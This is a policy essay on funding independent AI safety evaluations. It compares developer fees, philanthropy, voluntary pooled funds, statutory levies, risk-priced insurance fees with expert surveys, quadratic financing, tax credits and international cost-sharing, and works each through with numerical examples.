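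A common rule that requires every developer to keep a safety margin also prevents any of them from losing customers to a rival that skipped it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and finds little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

ARI (2026) has proposed such a system for the United States. Federal examiners would test covered developers' models and inspect their safety practices to determine whether each developer follows its safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. Licensed private evaluators might later assist, but only the government could impose binding consequences. ARI also proposed the tax credit in 2025, and the two ideas are compatible if the credit pays for work beyond what the law requires.

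For ordinary accidents, the legal minimum in Tsoy's model also has the advantage of needing no public money, unlike a subsidy. But the model assumes perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption when testers struggle to measure a safety margin at all.

Arbel makes two better arguments for payment. American politicians currently have little interest in mandates, and nobody yet knows how to make advanced models reliably safe, so a legislator who wanted to require safety would not know what the law should say. The political argument may not last, but the technical one will hold for some safeguards under any government, because even a law that makes developers install an existing monitor can't make anyone invent a better one by a given date.

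Governments should therefore require the margin that present models need and pay only for two other things. The first is reserves that any developer can use in an emergency, such as the chips and the response team. The second is safeguards that nobody has built yet. Governments can fund these with a prize or an advance commitment where they can write a clear specification, and with a research grant where they can't. If a new safeguard is shown to work at a reasonable cost, the law can require it of every developer, and the payments for it can stop.

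## Who bears the cost

A law that makes developers hold a safety margin costs the government little. The developer pays first, then recovers part of the cost by charging customers more or holding down its staff's pay. Economists call the final division of a cost its incidence, and it often differs from what the law intended.

### How a fee spreads

Suppose developers sell 100 million AI subscriptions at $20 a month, and a government charges them $1 a month for each one to pay for safety testing. Customers are sensitive to price, and 3 million of them leave for every $1 increase. Developers are less sensitive, and for every $1 less they keep per subscription, they offer 1 million fewer subscriptions and use the computing power for something else.

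If the price rises by 25 cents, customers buy 750,000 fewer subscriptions. Developers now keep $19.25 of each payment, 75 cents less than before, so they also offer 750,000 fewer. The market balances, with customers bearing a quarter of the fee and developers three-quarters. In general,

customers' share = s / (s + d)

where d is the number of subscriptions customers give up for each $1 increase in price, and s is the number developers withdraw for each $1 they lose. If the two numbers were the other way round, customers would bear three-quarters.

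It makes no difference who sends the money. If the law charged customers instead, they would pay the government $1 and the developer $19.25, which again comes to $20.25. (The formula assumes a competitive market. With only a few developers, the split also depends on how they compete.)

Shareholders and staff then bear the developers' 75 cents. Engineers who could easily get the same pay elsewhere will lose little, because they would leave if their developer cut their pay. Staff who own shares in the company lose in the same way as other shareholders.

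A fixed yearly fee doesn't depend on sales, so it doesn't change the developer's most profitable price, and shareholders bear nearly all of it at first. Taxpayers may bear some too. If a profitable US company can deduct a $50 million fee from its taxable income, its federal tax bill falls by 21% of the fee, or $10.5 million.

### Who pays for AI evaluation now

Donors pay for much of the independent work. METR, a non-profit evaluator, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its total contributions in 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC.

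The comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because donors often spread a commitment over several years. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), a group of donors gave about $38 million to a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's share is more than all the contributions it reported for the year, so some of the money must have counted towards other years.

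METR may now have more money than it can quickly turn into evaluations. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. At $15 million a year, $71 million would last almost five years, although METR has since taken on more work inside developers. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

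Private investors have also begun to fund testing. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a company that tests how well models do the work of particular industries, raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors will eventually want a profit, so it has to find customers for its tests.

The largest announced sum comes from a developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Spread evenly, that is at least $200 million a year each, about 20 times the yearly budget of CAISI, the US government's testing body. These sums are only expected, however, and the announcement does not specify how much will go to testing Anthropic's own models.

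Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but a framework it published in June already stated its preference for pooled or government funding in the long run, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The article adds that Accenture is free to work with other developers. Anthropic's position is sensible, but it has set no date for the change. Accenture also has its own $1 billion to recover, presumably by selling evaluations or related services, and developers are the obvious customers.

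### Donors with shares in AI companies

METR's website lists foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors. METR takes no money from AI companies. Some critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

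*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes this criticism most fully. Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, which in turn fund evaluators. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One evaluator's co-founder, for example, had worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a pollution inspector with similar links to BP and Shell.

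His map shows that the evaluators and the companies share some backers. It doesn't show that any backer influenced a finding, and he says his argument is about structure and public trust, not individual intentions. A donor who owns shares in one developer might also welcome harsh reports about its rivals. Still, he applies a fair test from METR's own conflict of interest policy: would a reasonable outsider who knew all the details trust the assessment materially less?

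Evaluators could make that test easier to apply by publishing how much of their income comes from each large donor and asking those donors to disclose any stakes in AI companies. They could also limit how much they take from any one donor. An evaluator could close if it lost a donor that supplies 60% of its income, but losing one that supplies 10% would do much less damage.

### A pooled fund paid for by developers

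Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator that worked with only one company would have to stop evaluating that company after a set period. The evaluator would also have a protected way to report interference, and the fund would penalise companies that retaliated.

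Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put that spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion for the top companies:

0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

They round this to $10 million to $50 million per company, which they say is comparable to what large US companies pay for their financial audits.

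Capital spending has risen sharply since Koivula and Tlaie wrote. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion that year. At 0.05%, the four would contribute $362.5 million, an average of about $91 million each. The $725 billion covers all of the companies' capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so it is a wider base than Koivula and Tlaie had in mind. If 60% of it were for general-purpose AI, the fund would receive $217.5 million.

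Either amount is more than twice the yearly budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, the largest public tester. Evaluators could not use that much money well at first, since even METR is small. A new fund could therefore start at a lower rate, such as 0.02%, and spend part of its income on training evaluators.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions, because a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company has little of it and would pay little directly, however dangerous its models were. The cloud company could recover some of its own contribution through higher rents, but all its customers would pay them, including those that never train a frontier model. A charge on the computing power used for training, whether owned or rented, would better target the developers whose models need testing.

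The fund's income would also fall if companies stopped building data centres, although the models in use would still need testing. Charging on a three-year average of spending would make the change more gradual. If spending fell to $425 billion after two years at $725 billion, a 0.05% charge would raise $312.5 million that year under the average, instead of $212.5 million.

### Why companies may not contribute enough

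Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection associations. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first TÜV. Boiler owners had a strong reason to join, because inspections reduced the risk of an explosion destroying their own factories. An AI developer gains much less from paying for tests of its rivals' models.

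Suppose five developers consider giving $10 million each to a voluntary fund, and each dollar in the fund is worth 30 cents to every developer because it makes the whole industry more trustworthy. If all five contribute, each receives $15 million in benefits, a net gain of $5 million. But a developer that stays out while the other four contribute gains $12 million, and if all five stay out for this reason, the fund gets no money.

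A conditional pledge can help. If nobody has to pay until all five developers have signed, one that refuses gets nothing, so each does better by signing. However, any one developer can then block the fund. A threshold of four would remove that veto, but each developer would then hope to be the one that stays out.

The AI Safety Fund, a voluntary fund, began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It makes grants for research, including work on evaluating frontier models. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first, but the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has since taken over. The initial sum was about what Koivula and Tlaie would expect each year from the smallest of their top companies. That fits the theory of free-riding, though the companies may have wanted to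 start small.

A levy avoids the problem because the law makes every developer pay. It also protects evaluators better than a voluntary fund would. If one developer supplied a third of a voluntary fund's money, it could pressure the people choosing evaluators by threatening to leave, even though it no longer chose the evaluators itself.

### Regulators that live on fees

Several US regulators already charge the industries they oversee.

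| Regulator | Main charge | Help for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | A share of its budget, about $362 million for 2026 | Companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for new drugs | About $4.7 million per application with clinical data in fiscal 2026, plus yearly fees for approved drugs | A small company can get its first application fee waived |
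| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $318 an hour for reviews in fiscal 2025, plus more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor | Applicants for advanced reactors pay $148 an hour from October 2025 |

The accounting board, which Congress created after Enron collapsed, is the closest model for AI. It inspects auditors, but most of its money comes from the companies they audit, which pay in proportion to their market value. Companies have a strong reason to pay because an auditor generally can't give a clean opinion to a company with an overdue fee. A 0.05% charge on the four technology companies would raise almost exactly the board's budget. That is a large charge, since the board's budget covers oversight of the auditors of thousands of companies.

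Companies that pay for safety reviews can gain influence over them even when they don't choose the reviewer, as US drug fees show. These fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of reviewing new drugs, and Congress has to renew them every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the fees and how quickly it will review applications. A 2008 study led by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems, although FDA researchers disputed its data. If an AI regulator has to negotiate fees with developers, it should therefore keep the length of reviews out of the negotiations.

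Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from fees. When reactors close, the owners of the remaining ones have to cover more of the shared costs, and in 2019 Congress capped the yearly fee per reactor. An AI regulator funded by fees from about five frontier developers could face the same problem much faster. If each developer paid $20 million and one left the market, the other four would each have to pay $25 million to keep the budget at $100 million.

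Fees don't protect a regulator from politicians either. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the accounting board, end its fee, and give its duties to another agency. The proposal failed in the Senate.

The reductions in the table matter because a flat charge takes a much larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $5 million fee is 10% of revenue for a developer that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. A percentage charge is fairer, and exempting the first $1 billion of AI spending would spare small firms without a sudden jump at the threshold. Firms that are exempt from paying should still be subject to testing. If a small developer builds a dangerous model, the fund can pay for the test with the larger developers' money.

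### Fees that rise with the danger

A levy based on size raises money but gives a developer no reason to be careful. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a charge that would also encourage care. Governments can't credibly promise to leave the victims of a major disaster without help, so taxpayers already carry part of the risk, and developers pay nothing for this protection. Trout would make the protection explicit by requiring developers above a certain size to buy government cover, at a price that rises with the risk, each time they train a frontier model.

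If experts thought a training run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $100 million. A developer that could halve the risk for $30 million would have a reason to do so, because its fee would fall by $50 million. By contrast, the US government set each nuclear plant's indemnity fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. Trout points out that this fee could not have encouraged operators to take more care, except by choosing a smaller plant.

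The hard part is estimating the risk. Trout would survey independent experts and the developers themselves every year, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of respondents say the risk is above 1 in 1,000, when the group predicted that only 20% would. Their score is ln(1.5), or 0.41. The other 70% score ln(0.7/0.8), or −0.13. The method relies on a common habit, which is that people who hold an opinion tend to think it more widespread than others do. A respondent who expects most others to be honest therefore does best by giving an honest answer. (The full method also rewards accurate predictions.)

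Developers would still want to understate the danger, because a lower estimate could save them far more than they earn from the survey. Trout suggests either a much larger reward for honesty or leaving out a developer's own answer when setting its fee. Under the second option, a developer can't lower its own fee but can raise its rivals'. Trout sees this as an advantage because it breaks up any agreement to understate the risk, but it also gives each developer a reason to exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models. Independent experts would therefore have to make up most of the sample, as Trout recommends.

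Experts can also answer honestly and all be wrong. The survey rewards them for reporting what they believe, and there is no long record of AI disasters against which to check those beliefs. In Trout's example, the question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If that were the only question, careful and careless developers of the same size would pay the same fee, much like the nuclear operators. To reward care, the survey would have to include questions about each developer's safeguards, and the experts would need to see evidence about them.

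Trout acknowledges that even a government could not fully compensate for the worst disasters. For those, the scheme works as a tax on risk rather than as insurance.

### Using the fees to fund research

Trout would return some of the money to developers through quadratic financing, a way of matching private contributions with public money. If contributors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

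F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If five developers each give $1 million to a project, the government adds $20 million to their $5 million, and the project receives $25 million. If one developer gives $5 million alone, the government adds nothing. The formula therefore directs public money to research that many developers find useful, which is the kind each is tempted to let the others fund.

It also meets Samuelson's condition for a public good, the rule that the beneficiaries' marginal values should add up to the marginal cost. If contributor i gives one more dollar, the project's funding rises by

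(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ) / √cᵢ

Contributors keep giving until their last dollar brings them a dollar of benefit. At that point, contributor i's marginal value for the project equals √cᵢ divided by the sum of all the square roots. These values sum to 1, the cost of one more dollar of research. Under the formula, the two people who each valued a public good at √Y each give a quarter of a unit, and the government adds half a unit to reach the efficient total of 1 unit.

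The same formula is easy to exploit. A developer could turn its $5 million into $25 million by secretly splitting it among five subsidiaries. Developers could also agree to support one another's favourite projects, which is easier when there are few developers. Trout notes both dangers and recommends basic defences against collusion and fraud.

The formula also counts only what the research is worth to contributors. Trout answers that accurate fees would make developers care about harm to everyone else. If the fees were too low, the matched funding would favour research that helps developers commercially. He considers the theory sound but says both the survey method and quadratic financing need more testing. He would also give the scheme an expiry date.

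Evaluators should not depend entirely on income from these fees. If the fees worked and halved the risks, revenue would halve too, but somebody would still have to check that the risks stayed low.

### Arbel's taxes and credits

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes using the tax system instead of a new insurance scheme. Developers would get a tax credit for safety research, and consumers would get one for buying AI products certified as reliable and safe, similar to tax credits for energy-efficient goods. Unsafe developers would pay tax surcharges or lose tax benefits they had received, and the government would redistribute the revenue from penalties.

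In the subscription example, developers could gain more from the consumer credit than subscribers would. Suppose every product qualifies and the government gives each subscriber $2 a month. Demand rises, and developers raise the price from $20 to $21.50. Subscribers then pay $19.50 after the credit, so they get 50 cents of the $2 and developers get $1.50. Taxpayers, including those who never use AI, pay the whole $2. If only some products qualified, their makers would also win customers from rivals, which is the effect Arbel wants.

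Since customers already pay for reliability, the credit would do more for the public if certification required protection against harm to outsiders.

The tax surcharge fits better with making developers pay for the risks they create. Arbel recognises that developers could relabel ordinary work to claim the credits, and suggests that the US tax agency use its experience with research credits, require detailed records and rely on industry benchmarks. That experience would help officials check spending, but not judge whether a safeguard works. A specialist evaluator should make that judgement, and the tax agency should only collect the money.

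### Six sources of money compared

The table rates each funding source on whether it can raise enough money, whether the money will last, whether payers can influence the evaluator, and how it affects small firms.

| Source | Adequacy | Stability | Independence | Fairness to small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees a developer pays its own evaluator | High for rich developers | Lasts as long as the contract | Weak | Poor, since a test can cost a small firm as much as a large one |
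| Voluntary pooled fund | Low if companies free-ride | Members can leave | Better, if the fund chooses evaluators | Good, if contributions depend on size |
| Levy set by law | High | Good, but varies with the industry's size | Strong, if developers don't negotiate the terms | Good with an exemption |
| General taxation | Potentially high, but small so far in the US | Depends on yearly budgets | Strong against developers, weaker against politicians | Good |
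| Philanthropy | Tens of millions of dollars | Depends on a few donors | Depends on what the donors own | Good |
| Insurance premiums | Enough only for risks that insurers will cover | Lasts while developers must insure | Fairly strong, since insurers lose money on undetected risks | Poor if insurers charge new firms more |

Anthropic chose the direct fee because it is the quickest to arrange, but it gives the evaluator the most to lose from an unfavourable report. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, adds that penalties for bad auditing can be trivial. The accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

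Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could support testing by charging developers less if they pass. But they note that AI could cause damage on a scale that ordinary insurance handles badly. An insurer that covers only the first $20 billion of damage also has no financial reason to pay for tests that only reduce damage above that amount.

A levy on large developers seems the best way to fund routine evaluations, because developers create the need for them and can afford the cost. General taxation is a suitable way to pay the permanent public staff who supervise the evaluators. Donations are most useful for work that neither developers nor governments want to fund, such as criticism of the official tests.

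### Countries with and without developers

Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, but an epidemic that began with an AI model could spread anywhere. The host countries collect most of the taxes on the developers' profits and employ most of their staff. Other countries share the danger but have no such companies to charge.

Foreign customers and shareholders would bear part of an American levy. In the subscription example, customers pay 25 cents of every $1 levied. If 60% of them live outside the United States, foreign customers pay 15 cents through higher prices, and foreign shareholders bear some of the rest. A host country that funds testing this way therefore shares the cost with people abroad.

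A jurisdiction with a large market can also charge foreign companies directly. The European Union does this with the biggest online platforms, most of which are American or Chinese. Under the Digital Services Act, each platform pays a yearly fee for its own supervision, up to 0.05% of its worldwide net income. In September 2025, an EU court annulled the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok because the European Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set its method for calculating the fees. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the error.

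Under the cap, a company with no profit pays nothing, however many users it has, so profitable companies have to cover more of the cost. This is an important weakness for AI because some frontier developers have spent years making losses while they built their most capable models. They would still have to pay a charge on revenue or computing power.

Small countries have less leverage over developers, since a developer could leave a market worth $5 million a year rather than pay a $10 million fee. Small countries could instead charge developers jointly, as EU members do, or share costs through an international fund. The United Nations divides its regular budget mainly by national income, with a discount for poorer countries. On its scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States would pay $22 million of a $100 million testing programme, China about $20 million, and the poorest countries as little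 as $1,000 each.

Dividing the cost by countries' AI spending instead of their income would put nearly all of it on the two main host countries. That follows the principle that whoever creates a risk should pay for it, but the hosts might then expect to control the tests. The two methods suit different expenses. Developers should pay for tests of their own models through a levy, wherever they are based. Countries could share the cost of published test methods according to income, because everyone can use them.

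Contributors may agree to a share and still pay it late, as the United States has often done with its UN dues. An international fund should therefore hold at least a year's spending in reserve before evaluators depend on it.
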